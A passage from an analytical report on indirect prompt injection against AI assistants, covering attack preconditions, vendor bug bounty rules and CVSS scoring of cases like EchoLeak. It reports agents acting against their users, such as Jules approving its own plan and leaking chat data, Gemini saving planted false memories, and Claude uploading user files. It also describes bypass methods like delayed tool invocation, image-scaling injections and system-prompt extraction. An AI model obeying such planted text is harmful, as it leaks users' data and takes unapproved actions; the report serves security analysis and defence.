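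Even a saved entry may have little effect on a model's answers. If the entry describes a recipe site as authoritative, the model might cite that site more often, or the entry might make no difference once a web search returns better sources. Measuring the effect would require asking the same questions with and without the entry, which Microsoft's study did not do.

### Notifications and shrunken images

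A phone assistant can read out messages from people who have never shared a file or calendar with its user. SafeBreach, the security company that worked with Nassi on the earlier calendar-invitation research, tested prompt injection through such messages on Google's Gemini voice assistant for Android. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) explains that the planted text could arrive through any app that shows notifications, including SMS, WhatsApp, Slack and Signal. The text reached the model when the user asked Gemini to read her notifications, which people tend to do by voice when they aren't holding the phone.

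In one demonstration, Gemini announced a fake message from the user's manager asking him to upload his research documents to a Google Drive folder. The attacker had to know the manager's name for this version, but another version used the first real name among the waiting notifications, so the same text could work on strangers.

Google had by then blocked planted instructions that tell Gemini to wait for the user's next reply before using a tool. SafeBreach got past this by having Gemini ask a harmless question along with a request for permission that the user would not notice. The user's "yes" to the harmless question then seemed to authorise the action. With this method, the researchers opened a window, started a Zoom video stream and saved a false name in Gemini's memory. They also scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm. Gemini's memory is tied to the user's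 Google account, so an injection on their phone could also affect Gemini on their computer or smart speaker.

SafeBreach reported the findings on 17 August 2025 and published them on 3 June 2026. Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that improvements to its content classifier, which looks for malicious text, had mitigated the attacks. Outsiders' messages still reach the model when users ask about their notifications, so the protection depends on how well the classifier recognises attacks that use new wording.

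Images can carry instructions that users cannot see. Assistants often shrink large images before passing them to the model, and each pixel in the smaller version is a blend of several from the original. An attacker who knows how the software blends them can alter selected pixels so that the picture looks ordinary at full size but shows written instructions when shrunk. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025) describes successful attacks on Gemini's command-line tool and web interface, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and an assistant called Genspark. The researchers first had to work out which shrinking method each product used.

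In the command-line test, the user uploaded a picture, and Gemini emailed data from her Google Calendar to the attacker. Gemini could do this because she had connected it through MCP to Zapier, a service that links apps, and the default configuration for that connection approved every tool call automatically. If the configuration had required her approval, she could have stopped the email, though she would not have known why a picture had led to it.

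Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or show users the version the model receives. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original image, so even a careful user would not have seen the version the model received. Trail of Bits does not report whether any of the vendors changed how their products handle images.

### What a reply can do to its reader

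An assistant's reply can also cause harm when the chat page displays it. The page turns the model's output into headings, links and images, so if planted text controls part of that output, the attacker also controls some of what the user sees and what their browser does.

When a reply contains an image, the browser requests it automatically, as in EchoLeak, and the image's address can carry data to the attacker's server. Even if the address contains no private data, the request reveals the user's IP address and when the reply appeared. A link can carry data in the same way, but only if the user clicks it. Text alone sends nothing, so the attacker needs the user to believe it and act on it.

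In Reprompt and CoSnitch, the data leaked when Copilot itself fetched a web address, so stopping Copilot's page from displaying images would not have prevented it.

*ChatGPhish*, from the identity-security company Permiso, shows how a reply can mislead its reader. In spring 2026, Permiso's researchers added instructions to the README of a GitHub project, opened the page in Firefox and used a menu option to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT produced a real summary, followed by a false notice that someone had added a new device to the user's account, with a link to a site the researchers had chosen. An ordinary web page that they hosted produced similar results. Firefox was not at fault, since it only passed the page to ChatGPT.

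In another version, the notice contained a QR code. A user who scans it opens the attacker's site on her phone, where protections in her desktop browser don't apply. A third version loaded an image through a link-shortening service, which gave the researchers the user's IP address, details of her browser and the time of the reply. Permiso's first report to OpenAI mentioned "data exfiltration", but none of its published examples takes anything from the user's conversations or files.

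The attacker must be able to write on the web page, so Permiso overstates the attack's reach when it says an attacker can add the text to any page. The user must also ask for a summary. Permiso argues that she will then trust a warning because it appears inside ChatGPT. That is reasonable, but Permiso didn't test it on users or report how often ChatGPT followed the instructions. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) points out that the attack does not compromise ChatGPT itself. To lose her account, the user would still have to follow the link and enter her password.

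Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April 2026 and sent a revised report on 1 May, which was later marked as a duplicate of an earlier one. OpenAI had announced no fix when Permiso published its findings on 29 May.

Removing the link and the QR code would make the false notice less dangerous, but the notice could still give a phone number, as Rehberger's 2023 malware warning in Google Docs did. A spoken reply gives the user even less to check. A driver who hears Gemini read out a request from her manager can't see which app it came through or who sent it until she stops and looks at her phone.

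## User activation and other preconditions

The driver would not have heard the false request if she hadn't asked Gemini to read out her notifications. Her question activated the attack, which also required that Gemini could read notifications on her phone and that the attacker could message her. Some preconditions last much longer than others. Asking about notifications takes a few seconds, while a mailbox may stay linked to an assistant for years.

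### What may have to be true first

Six preconditions recur in the attacks on assistants. Few attacks need all of them.

| Precondition | Who controls it | How long it lasts | Would the user see it as consent to the harmful act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is enabled | The vendor, an administrator or the user | Until someone turns it off | No. She may not know it is on |
| The item is shared or opened | The attacker shares it, and the user may have to open or upload it | A shared item stays until someone removes it | No. At most she agreed to look at a file |
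| The user asks something relevant | The user, although the attacker can write text that matches many questions | One request, but she may ask again tomorrow | No. She wanted an answer |
| A tool has already been used in the session | The user's earlier request and the product's rules | Often until the chat ends | No. She wanted the tool for another task |
| An approval or trust decision was given earlier | The user or whoever configured the assistant | From one action to indefinitely | Partly. She agreed to something, but rarely to this |
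| A connector is linked | The user or an administrator | Until someone removes the link | No. She allowed access for her own requests |

The vendor's default often determines whether a feature is on, because many users never change it. Users may also have a reason to keep the default. They can set Google Calendar to accept invitations only from known senders, but Nassi and colleagues note Google's warning that this setting may reveal to other senders that they aren't in the user's contacts.

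Some attacks require only that an item be shared with the target, not that the target open it. In GeminiJack, according to Adversa AI's *Top 10 zero-click attacks against AI agents* (August 2026), the target received no notification of the shared document. As Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* points out, an instruction planted in a calendar entry persists with the entry, so it can take effect much later, when the user asks a question that triggers it.

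Google's help page *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* describes a victim who "unintentionally references this malicious content in prompts". That fits a user who asks for a summary of a malicious document. It fits less well when a user asks what is on her calendar this week, because the assistant retrieves the attacker's invitation without her referring to it.

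Linking a connector is more deliberate, but users usually do it for one purpose, and the assistant can then use the link for others. ShadowLeak was an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which carries out long research tasks. Once the victim had linked her Gmail account, a single email with hidden instructions could make the agent send out information from her inbox. OpenAI fixed the flaw in September 2025. Adversa AI lists other connectors that could carry similar instructions, including Drive, Dropbox, SharePoint and Teams.

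ZombieAgent, a later attack on ChatGPT's connectors, also wrote the attacker's rules into the assistant's memory. The assistant then repeated the hidden actions whenever the user gave it a task, so the attacker no longer needed the user to ask about a particular subject. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in December 2025.

### The Colab flaw that needed a paste

On 29 November 2023, Johann Rehberger reported a flaw in Colab AI, the chat assistant in Google's notebook service. Google later renamed the assistant Gemini in Colab. Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* (2024) describes how he first got the assistant to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which included a request not to display images. Google's developers had apparently recognized that data could leak through images and tried to prevent it with this instruction.

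Rehberger found a way around the instruction. The assistant displayed an image whose address carried the previous chat message to his server.

At that time, Colab didn't automatically add the notebook to the assistant's prompt. The attack worked only if the user pasted hostile text into the chat, so Rehberger thought its severity was low. He reported the flaw immediately because he was certain Google would eventually add the notebook's content to the prompt. Google confirmed and fixed the flaw but paid no reward, and closed the ticket in January 2024.

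Later in 2024, Google started adding notebook content to the prompt automatically. Instructions that an outsider had written into a notebook could then reach the model whenever someone opened it and asked Gemini for help. If images had still loaded, that request could have sent the notebook's code and the chat history to a stranger. The fault in the image display would have been the one Rehberger reported in 2023, but the user would no longer have had to carelessly paste in a stranger's instructions. Asking about a shared notebook, which is what the assistant is for, would have been enough.

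Links were still a risk when Rehberger published the case. Colab sent clicked links through a Google page that asked the user to confirm before going to an outside site, but links to Google's own domains skipped this page. Anyone can host a small program on Google's Apps Script service, so an attacker's link could lead to a Google address. In Rehberger's demonstration, a notebook made Gemini ask the user for personal information and then offer a link. Clicking it sent the user's name and email address, along with the notebook's source code, to his script. The code's output stayed private only because Colab didn't include it in the prompt.

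This second attack required much more of the victim, who had to answer the questions and click. After the fix for images, the notebook could still mislead the model, but the victim asking for help was no longer enough for an attack to succeed.

### Delayed tool invocation

Also in November 2023, Rehberger noticed a safeguard in Bard, the assistant Google later renamed Gemini. When Bard analysed an image containing planted instructions, it called its extensions for flights, hotels and YouTube, but not the Workspace extension, which could read the user's email and documents. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, published in 2024, infers that Google had barred the Workspace extension during any turn (one user message and the assistant's response) in which the assistant read untrusted text.

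The bar lasted for one turn, but the planted text stayed in the context for the rest of the chat. Rehberger took advantage of the gap:

1. The attacker sends an email that describes a task for the assistant to carry out at the user's next request.
2. The user asks Gemini about the email. The planted task enters the chat, but Gemini does not act on it yet.
3. She sends another message, which can be about something else.
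4. Gemini calls the Workspace extension, finds a document in her Drive and copies its text into the chat.

He called this delayed tool invocation. The tool call in the last step followed a user message, so a rule that checked only the current turn would not block it.

The harm was limited because the document went only into the user's own chat. Google had already stopped Gemini from sending data out through images. Google told Rehberger that it was tracking the problem. But according to Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini’s long-term memory*, which draws on reporting by Ars Technica, Google took no further steps because there was no longer a known way to get the data out. That reasoning didn't account for tools that could do harm inside the user's account without stealing data, as Rehberger showed in February 2025 with Gemini's memory.

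Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes an attack in which a user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks for a summary. Gemini produces a normal summary, followed by the planted instructions and an offer to tell her more. Answering either yes or no is enough to trigger the memory tool. Gemini then saves several false facts, including her age, and gives the false age when asked. At the time of the test, memory was available only to paying Gemini Advanced subscribers.

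Gemini showed a notice when it used the memory tool, with a link to the saved entries, so an attentive user could have deleted them. Google assessed both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. The attack required a paid subscription, an uploaded document and a reply in the same chat, which supports Google's view of the likelihood. But the reply was easy to obtain because Gemini had just prompted the user for one. Rehberger argued that the effect on an individual could still be significant, and recommended that Gemini require the user's confirmation before saving anything new.

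Nassi and colleagues used the same delay in early 2025 to turn on a boiler after the user said thank you. Google had blocked such delayed instructions by August 2025, and Gemini refused every one that SafeBreach tried. Gemini would still open a window if the user asked directly or agreed when Gemini asked whether to open it.

SafeBreach inferred that Google had begun comparing the user's last message with Gemini's last reply to see whether a short answer made sense as permission. Such a check can accept a "yes" from a user who did not understand the question. Users are more likely to answer a voice assistant, because Gemini turns on the microphone after asking a question. The classifier improvements that Google confirmed in November 2025 also mitigated these delayed calls.

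Rehberger returned to the subject in a March 2026 talk. The talk's abstract, Thinkst's *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026), mentions "intent activation tricks" that get past existing defences. *Delayed Tool Invocation*, a set of notes on the talk, explains that mentioning email or a calendar in the first message makes the Workspace tool available for that session. Planted text can then use the tool in the same turn. In another demonstration, a document's title alone seems to have made Gemini use a Google Home speaker. Rehberger suspects that the software treated the title as a sign of what the user wanted.

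These details are second-hand, and Rehberger was working from Gemini's behaviour, without access to its code. The claim about the first message also does not fit easily with his earlier test, in which the user asked about an email and the attack still did not run until her next message. Google may have changed the rule in between. If the notes are right, an employee who starts by asking about her inbox has already made the tool available to anyone whose text Gemini reads while answering.

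### Trust that lasts and approval by silence

A decision to trust a folder can last as long as the folder, while a session normally ends within hours. Adversa AI's TrustFall research covered four command-line coding assistants: Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. All four ran a project's MCP servers once the developer accepted a prompt to trust the folder, and the default answer was yes in each.

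According to Adversa AI, Anthropic declined the report on the grounds that accepting the trust question is consent to the project's entire configuration. That is a reasonable reading of the question's purpose, but the developer may not have intended such broad consent, since she may have opened the folder only to ask whether the code was safe. The folder also stays trusted if a colleague accepts an outsider's changes next month, even though part of its configuration did not exist when she said yes.

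When Claude Code runs in an automated job on GitHub, nobody sees the trust question. Whoever set up the job has in effect answered it for every pull request the job processes, including those from strangers.

A user normally has to turn on auto-approval, but Google's coding agent Jules treated silence as approval. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules* describes a test in which Jules visited a web page with planted instructions and proposed a plan that followed them. After 30 seconds without an answer, Jules approved its own plan. It then sent information from earlier in the chat to an outside site by putting it in the address of an image and loading the image.

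Google later extended the wait to two minutes. This helps users who are watching the screen, but people give work to a coding agent partly so that they can do something else. If a user was away for the whole wait, the plan would be recorded as approved even though she had never read it.

Approval means more when it covers one action and the user can see what that action will affect. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks Gemini to delete her Saturday events, and Gemini lists the events and asks her to confirm. If she agrees, she knowingly consents to that deletion, whereas a developer who trusts a folder does not knowingly consent to a program hidden in its settings.

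Vendors can also change these preconditions without any action by the user. According to Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Google uses a central set of policies to control when confirmation is required and which tools may follow one another. It can tighten these rules with a configuration update, much faster than it can retrain a model. An attack that previously worked without confirmation might then require it. Google could also loosen a rule just as quickly if users complained about too many confirmation requests.

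### What people mean by "zero-click"

Researchers and vendors use "zero-click" in two senses. In the strict sense, only the attacker has to act. For example, an outsider opens a GitHub issue, an automated job passes it to an agent, and the agent leaks a credential. In the looser sense, the victim may act but makes no mistake. Adversa AI defines a zero-click attack as one in which the victim "takes no action outside their normal workflow". Asking an assistant a routine question counts as part of that workflow.

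EchoLeak is zero-click only in the looser sense, because Copilot read the attacker's email only when retrieving it to answer an employee's question. A strictly zero-click attack would have needed no action from the user. The case study *EchoLeak* therefore goes too far when it describes the attack as working "without user interaction". An employee who asked Copilot nothing until Microsoft patched the flaw would have lost nothing to the attack.

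Adversa's list of ten attacks includes TrustFall, which needs no click in an automated job but does need a developer to accept the trust question when she runs the assistant herself. The list also includes PleaseFix, a group of attacks on AI browsers. In the first version, disclosed in March 2026, the user asked Perplexity's Comet browser to accept a meeting invitation. Adversa calls the version shown at Black Hat that August "properly zero-click", although the user still had to ask for a summary of her inbox. People ask for inbox summaries far more often than they accept a stranger's invitation, so the later version was easier to activate.

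Rehberger uses "zero-click" more narrowly still, to mean that the data leaves without a click. He applied it to the image flaw in Colab, even though in 2023 the user had to paste the hostile text herself, because no click was needed to send the data once the assistant produced the image. He called the attack one-click when the user had to click a link to send the data. Varonis's "one click" for Reprompt refers instead to the victim's click on the link that starts the attack.

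Nassi and colleagues call a calendar attack "1/2-click". It needs the user to ask about her meetings, which suggests "1-click", but she probably asks several times a day anyway, which suggests "0-click". Their scoring is more informative than this label because it separates no interaction (3 points) from a frequent request (2), a rare one (1) and extensive involvement (0). On their scale, whether the request is common matters more than whether one is needed at all. For most of their scenarios, replacing the 2 for a frequent request with a 3 would raise the average likelihood score from 2.5 to 2.67, which is still "very likely". Replacing it with a 1 would lower the score to 2.33, or "likely".

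CVSS includes user interaction in a flaw's severity score. Version 3 has two values for it, "none" and "required". Version 4 splits "required" into "active" and "passive", as CERT/CC's *User Interaction* explains. Interaction is active when the user consciously does something specific with the attacker's material or undermines a protection, and passive when it is limited and involuntary. Pasting hostile text into Colab would be active. An ordinary question to Copilot fits best under passive because the user did not choose any contact with the attacker's email, although "involuntary" is an awkward word for a question the user chose to type.

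What a user must do to trigger an attack affects what a company can usefully tell its staff. It can warn them against pasting text from strangers into an AI assistant, but it can't sensibly warn them against asking the assistant about the budget. If the attack needs no user action, advice to staff can't help, and whoever configured the automation has to change it.

Scheduled features blur the line between the two usages. *Plan ahead with scheduled actions in the Gemini app* (Citron, 2025) announced that users could have Gemini summarise their calendar and unread emails every morning. A user sets this up once, and the summaries then run without a new request. If an attacker emails her three months later, Gemini can read the message before she is awake. Her only action came long before the attack, so it is hard to say whether the attack is zero-click.

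### How 10,000 emails might produce 20 victims

Preconditions can greatly reduce the number of people an attack affects, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an attacker sends planted text to 10,000 people. The assistant feature is on for 40 per cent of them, and 20 per cent of those ask a question that brings up the text. The model complies in 5 per cent of these cases, and the permission the attack needs is active in half of those. The attack can then succeed against 20 of the 10,000 people.

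In the second version, the assistant reads new items automatically and already has the permission, so the injected text reaches the model for every user who has the feature on and causes harm whenever the model follows it.

| Stage | Ordinary use | Automatic reading and standing permission |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Feature is on | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Assistant reads the text | 800 | 4,000 |
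| Model complies | 40 | 200 |
| Needed permission is active | 20 | 200 |

The model is equally easy to mislead in both versions, but the second has ten times as many victims. Automatic reading multiplies the number by five, and standing permission doubles it. Halving the model's compliance rate in the second version alone would still leave 100 victims, five times as many as in the first.

Real permission rates could well be above 50 per cent. Adversa AI reports that 98 of the 100 commercial agents it scored combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to act externally. This figure measures what the products can do rather than how each customer has configured them, but it suggests that many users would not have to grant any new permissions.

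Multiplying the percentages assumes that the conditions are independent, or that each share was measured only among people who had passed the previous stage. The conditions are often not independent. Suppose a survey found that 20 per cent of all recipients would ask the assistant a relevant question. Only people with the feature on can ask, so these 2,000 people are already among the 4,000 who have it on. Applying the 40 per cent as well would count the feature twice and give 20 victims instead of 50.

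People who ask about their email are also likely to have granted the needed permission, because they tend to be those who have linked a mailbox. If all 800 people who asked had granted it, there would be 40 victims, even if only half of everyone with the feature had done so.

The 5 per cent is the hardest figure to interpret. It could mean that the model complies at random in one case out of 20. But the recipients may all be using the same model and receiving the same text, so their results could be correlated. At the extreme, the text has a 5 per cent chance of working on everyone and otherwise works on no one. The average number of victims under ordinary use is still 20, but an attack usually has none and occasionally has 400. With automatic reading and standing permission, the bad outcome is 4,000 victims.

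Tests give some reason to expect uneven results. Gemini refused SafeBreach's first delayed instructions every time, while PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork succeeded in all five trials. These tests don't establish a success rate across millions of users, but neither result looks like random compliance one time in 20.

Repetition makes the difference larger. If a planted calendar entry appeared in a daily summary for 30 days, and the model had an independent 5 per cent chance of complying each morning, it would comply at least once for about 79 per cent of users, or more than 3,100 of the 4,000 people with the feature on. If the model reliably resisted that text, repetition would add no harm.

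## How vendors classify reports and rate their severity

When a vendor's security team receives a report, it first decides whether the behaviour is a vulnerability and then how severe it is. These decisions affect how soon engineers fix the problem, how much the researcher is paid and whether the public hears about it. Estimates of how many people an attack could harm rarely determine the outcome. Google closed the reports on Docs and Slides as intended behaviour but fixed the flaw in Colab. The rules that vendors publish explain much of the difference.

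### Microsoft's scale

Microsoft rates prompt injection by what the attacker achieves and what the victim has to do. In November 2024 its severity table for AI systems looked like this:

| What the injection allows | User interaction | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing another user's data, or performing privileged actions on that user's behalf | None ("zero click" is the example) | Critical |
| Stealing another user's data, or performing privileged actions on that user's behalf | Some, such as one or more clicks | Important |
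| Influencing the output | Makes no difference | Content-related issue |

Microsoft does not give content-related issues a severity rating and assesses them separately under its responsible AI principles. The contractor's false launch date would count as a content-related issue.

The false entry that Varonis planted in Copilot's memory is harder to classify. Saving it might count as a privileged action because it changed the victim's account. But the entry could only influence later answers, which suggests a content issue.

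The scale has changed since Microsoft introduced it in 2023. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* used the term "command injection" to make clear that inserting text into a prompt is a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes the model's behaviour. A command that made the model perform a completely different task would count, but adding irrelevant information wouldn't. Microsoft assigned a higher severity if other users saw the manipulated response or if it affected decisions about them, and it excluded cases in which only the attacker saw it.

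If Gemini were a Microsoft product, HiddenLayer's attack on Gemini in Slides, which produced a poem in place of a summary, would probably have counted as a vulnerability under the 2023 description. Under the 2024 table, it would be a content issue. The 2024 table is clearer about theft and clicks, but it treats misleading output as less serious.

Microsoft's ratings don't always match the table. SearchLeak required the victim to click a link, which should have made it Important, yet Microsoft rated it critical in June 2026. Microsoft may have revised the scale by then, or its staff may have departed from it. Microsoft describes the ratings as guidelines, also considers ease of exploitation, and reserves the right to change the classifications at any time.

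### Google pays for the consequence

Google began offering rewards for bugs in its generative AI products in October 2023. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company received more than 140 reports in the first year, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, which was close to the rate for its other products.

Google handled these reports under its programme for abuse risks, meaning features that someone can use to cause harm. In March 2025, its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered injections that the victim couldn't see and that changed her account or anything she owned. The reward depended on impact and probability. A high-impact attack could earn up to $13,337 if Google considered it probable, but only $1,337 if it didn't. Google rated an attack as less probable if the attacker needed to guess the victim's ID or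 have access to her device, or if she was likely to notice the attack.

On 6 October 2025 Google moved AI issues into their own programme, with a single set of rules for security flaws and abuse (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, an issue qualifies if interaction with a generative model is an integral part of it. This test is similar to checking whether an attack would work if the model ignored the planted text. Cursor's MCPoison flaw would not have qualified as an AI issue in a Google product, because it needed no model.

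TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* counts eight categories:

| Category | What the attacker has to achieve |
|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Change the victim's account or data, with a clear security impact |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Get the victim's sensitive information out without her approval |
| Phishing enablement | Plant convincing HTML on a Google-branded site that persists, reaches other users and carries no "user-generated content" warning |
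| Model theft | Copy a model's complete, confidential parameters |
| Context manipulation | Persistently manipulate another user's AI environment |
| Access control bypass | Get past access controls to data that isn't security-sensitive |
| Unauthorised product use | Turn on server-side features without permission |
| Denial of service | Persistently stop an AI service from working for other users |

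Payment also depends on the product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes three product tiers. The flagship tier covers Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Calendar. The standard tier includes AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the remaining Workspace applications. The third tier covers most other AI features.

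Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of a rogue action in a flagship product and up to $15,000 in a standard one. Reports of data exfiltration can bring $15,000 in either, and $10,000 in a third-tier product. For phishing enablement and model theft, Google pays up to $5,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. Bonuses for novelty and a well-written report can raise the top payment to $30,000.

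News reports disagreed about whether Google's programme covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek listed it among the exclusions, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues, while TechRadar listed it among the vulnerabilities covered. Examples of qualifying bugs, relayed by OODA Loop, resolve most of the conflict. One is an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and another makes an assistant summarise all of someone's email and send the summary to the attacker. Google pays for what an injection leads to, so showing that Gemini followed injected instructions is not enough.

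The programme rewards attacks that reach stage five of the five stages from text to harm. Using a calendar invitation to make Gemini open the windows would qualify as a rogue action. The programme excludes attacks that stop at stage three, such as the one that produced Gemini's poem in Slides.

Google asks people to report content problems through the feedback buttons in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the buttons record the model version and the user's context, which safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and train against it. That is a good reason to collect reports there, but a researcher who uses the button gives up any reward.

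Researchers have still found plenty to report despite the exclusions. An invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports on AI products and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts Google's total payments for AI issues that year at $890,000.

### How often an attack has to work

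OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for problems that pose a real risk but don't meet its definition of a security vulnerability. The programme covers third-party prompt injection in agents, including ChatGPT's agent and browser. To qualify, the attacker's text must "reliably hijack" a victim's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50 per cent of the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope.

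OpenAI's bug bounty also covers flaws in connectors and MCP integrations that someone could use to cause material harm, and it pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* adds that there must be clear steps to address the problem, because OpenAI won't pay for "general product improvements". A researcher who reports only that the model trusts documents too much would struggle to meet that condition.

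A threshold makes reports practical to verify. Google explains that a model may respond differently to the same input even when nothing else has changed. A reviewer who can't reproduce an attack doesn't know whether she made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred attempts. If attempts are independent, five give her a 97 per cent chance of seeing an attack that works half the time, but only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing one that works once in a hundred. She would need 299 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the rarer attack.

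Reviewers also have far more to read. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, there are 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report has become three times as long, now that researchers use AI agents to find flaws and write them up. Google stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme from 1 October 2026. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes the decision to a surge of invalid, AI-generated submissions.

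*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that 50 per cent is far too high, because a flaw can do substantial damage even if it is reproducible in only one scenario. In the invented example of 10,000 recipients, a model that complied only 5 per cent of the time could still produce 200 victims, and repeated attempts could produce more.

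The essay also quotes a more flexible rule from the programme's page on Bugcrowd, which hosts the programme. OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" with a high impact if the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke. It isn't clear how OpenAI reconciles this with the 50 per cent rule. When the essay appeared, the programme had rewarded six reports, and its recent average payment was $250, the minimum. The essay gives robust products as the most likely explanation for these figures, but notes that outsiders can't check this because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why.

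Anthropic's public bug bounty covers its infrastructure and code. It excludes problems with the model's content and responses, such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and provides an email address for reporting them. Data theft by prompt injection is hard to classify under this division because it causes a security breach by misleading the model.

Johann Rehberger tested that boundary in late 2025 with Claude's Code Interpreter, a tool that runs code in an isolated environment. According to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, he used prompt injection to make Claude upload a user's data to his own Anthropic account through the company's API. Anthropic now treats such vulnerabilities as reportable. It advised users to monitor Claude or turn off the access, a precaution that doesn't fix the vulnerability.

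Anthropic runs a separate programme for model safety. Researchers must apply to join and sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. For Claude Code, Anthropic asks researchers to send detailed reproduction steps and allow time for a fix before publishing. Google describes its approach as "we buy bugs, not silence", but it also requires reasonable notice from anyone who wants a reward.

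### CVE records for software that nobody installs

A vendor can fix a flaw and pay the person who reported it without leaving a public record. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program assign CVE identifiers to flaws. A large company is usually the authorised organisation for its own products, so it decides, at least at first, whether a flaw in them gets an identifier.

The CVE system was developed around software that customers install and update themselves. A vendor fixes a hosted assistant on its own servers, so it has less reason to publish anything. The CVE Program does allow identifiers for hosted services, and Microsoft assigned them to EchoLeak and SearchLeak. Even with nothing to update, a company can learn from such a record that its data may have been exposed and that its old logs are worth checking.

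Vendors are inconsistent about issuing CVEs, even for software that customers run themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* mentions three CVEs in Anthropic's MCP server for Git, the system that tracks changes to code. An attacker could exploit those flaws through a hostile repository to insert a backdoor. Yet the vendors issued no CVEs for the Comment and Control attacks, which is hard to justify when projects may keep running an old version of an agent.

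Google's main programme will automatically disclose reports sent on or after 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix. Google didn't mention its AI programme when announcing this rule. If the rule also applied there, reports of stolen email could qualify, but reports of phishing would rarely earn enough.

### How one value makes EchoLeak critical

A CVE record usually includes a CVSS score, which an analyst calculates from a short list of choices called a vector. Microsoft's vector for EchoLeak uses CVSS version 3.1 and gives a score of 9.3 out of 10.

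| Measure | Value for EchoLeak | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality impact | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity impact | Low | 0.22 |
| Availability impact | None | 0 |

"Scope: changed" means that the attack affects something beyond the component with the flaw. The calculation has three steps:

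1. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89.
2. The three impacts combine as 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0), which is 0.6568. The formula for changed scope turns this into an impact of 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵, or about 4.72.
3. The score is 1.08 × (3.89 + 4.72), or about 9.29, which the standard rounds up to 9.3.

If user interaction is rated "required" instead, its weight falls from 0.85 to 0.62. Exploitability drops to about 2.84, and the score becomes 1.08 × (2.84 + 4.72), or about 8.16, which rounds up to 8.2. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores from 9.0 are critical, so this change alone lowers EchoLeak's rating from critical to high.

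Read literally, the standard supports a score of 8.2, because an employee had to ask Copilot something for the attack to succeed. Microsoft's choice of "none" for user interaction fits the looser sense of "zero-click", in which the victim does nothing unusual. Either choice is defensible, which is a good reason to check the vectors before comparing two products' scores.

Version 4 of CVSS handles this case better, because its "passive" grade suits an ordinary question to Copilot. It also separates two kinds of difficulty that version 3.1 combines. Attack complexity now covers the defences an attacker has to get past, while a new measure, attack requirements, records whether success depends on conditions in the target system that the attacker doesn't control. The standard's examples include winning a race condition, so SearchLeak, which relied on one, might score "present". Version 4 looks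 up the final score in groups of vectors that experts have ranked, so nobody can repeat the EchoLeak calculation by changing one weight.

Neither version of CVSS measures how often a model follows injected instructions. The closest metric is probably attack requirements, since an attacker may also need several attempts to exploit a race condition, but the standard was designed for ordinary software. The base score also ignores how many people have a feature turned on. Under version 3.1, analysts are supposed to assume that the product is in the vulnerable configuration, so a flaw in a connector that 1% of customers have linked gets the same score as a flaw in one that everybody uses. A company can adjust the published base score for its own circumstances.

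### The argument for "intended behaviour"

A score matters only if the vendor accepts that there is a vulnerability to score. Google has never published a full defence of its decisions on Docs and Slides, but they fit an argument like this:

1. A vulnerability is a way to break a boundary that the product promises to maintain, such as the rule that only its owner can read a mailbox.
2. An assistant that reads files never promised to ignore the text in them.
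3. If planted text changes only what the assistant writes, no data leaves and nobody's account changes, so no other promised boundary is broken.
4. Steered output alone is therefore not a vulnerability.

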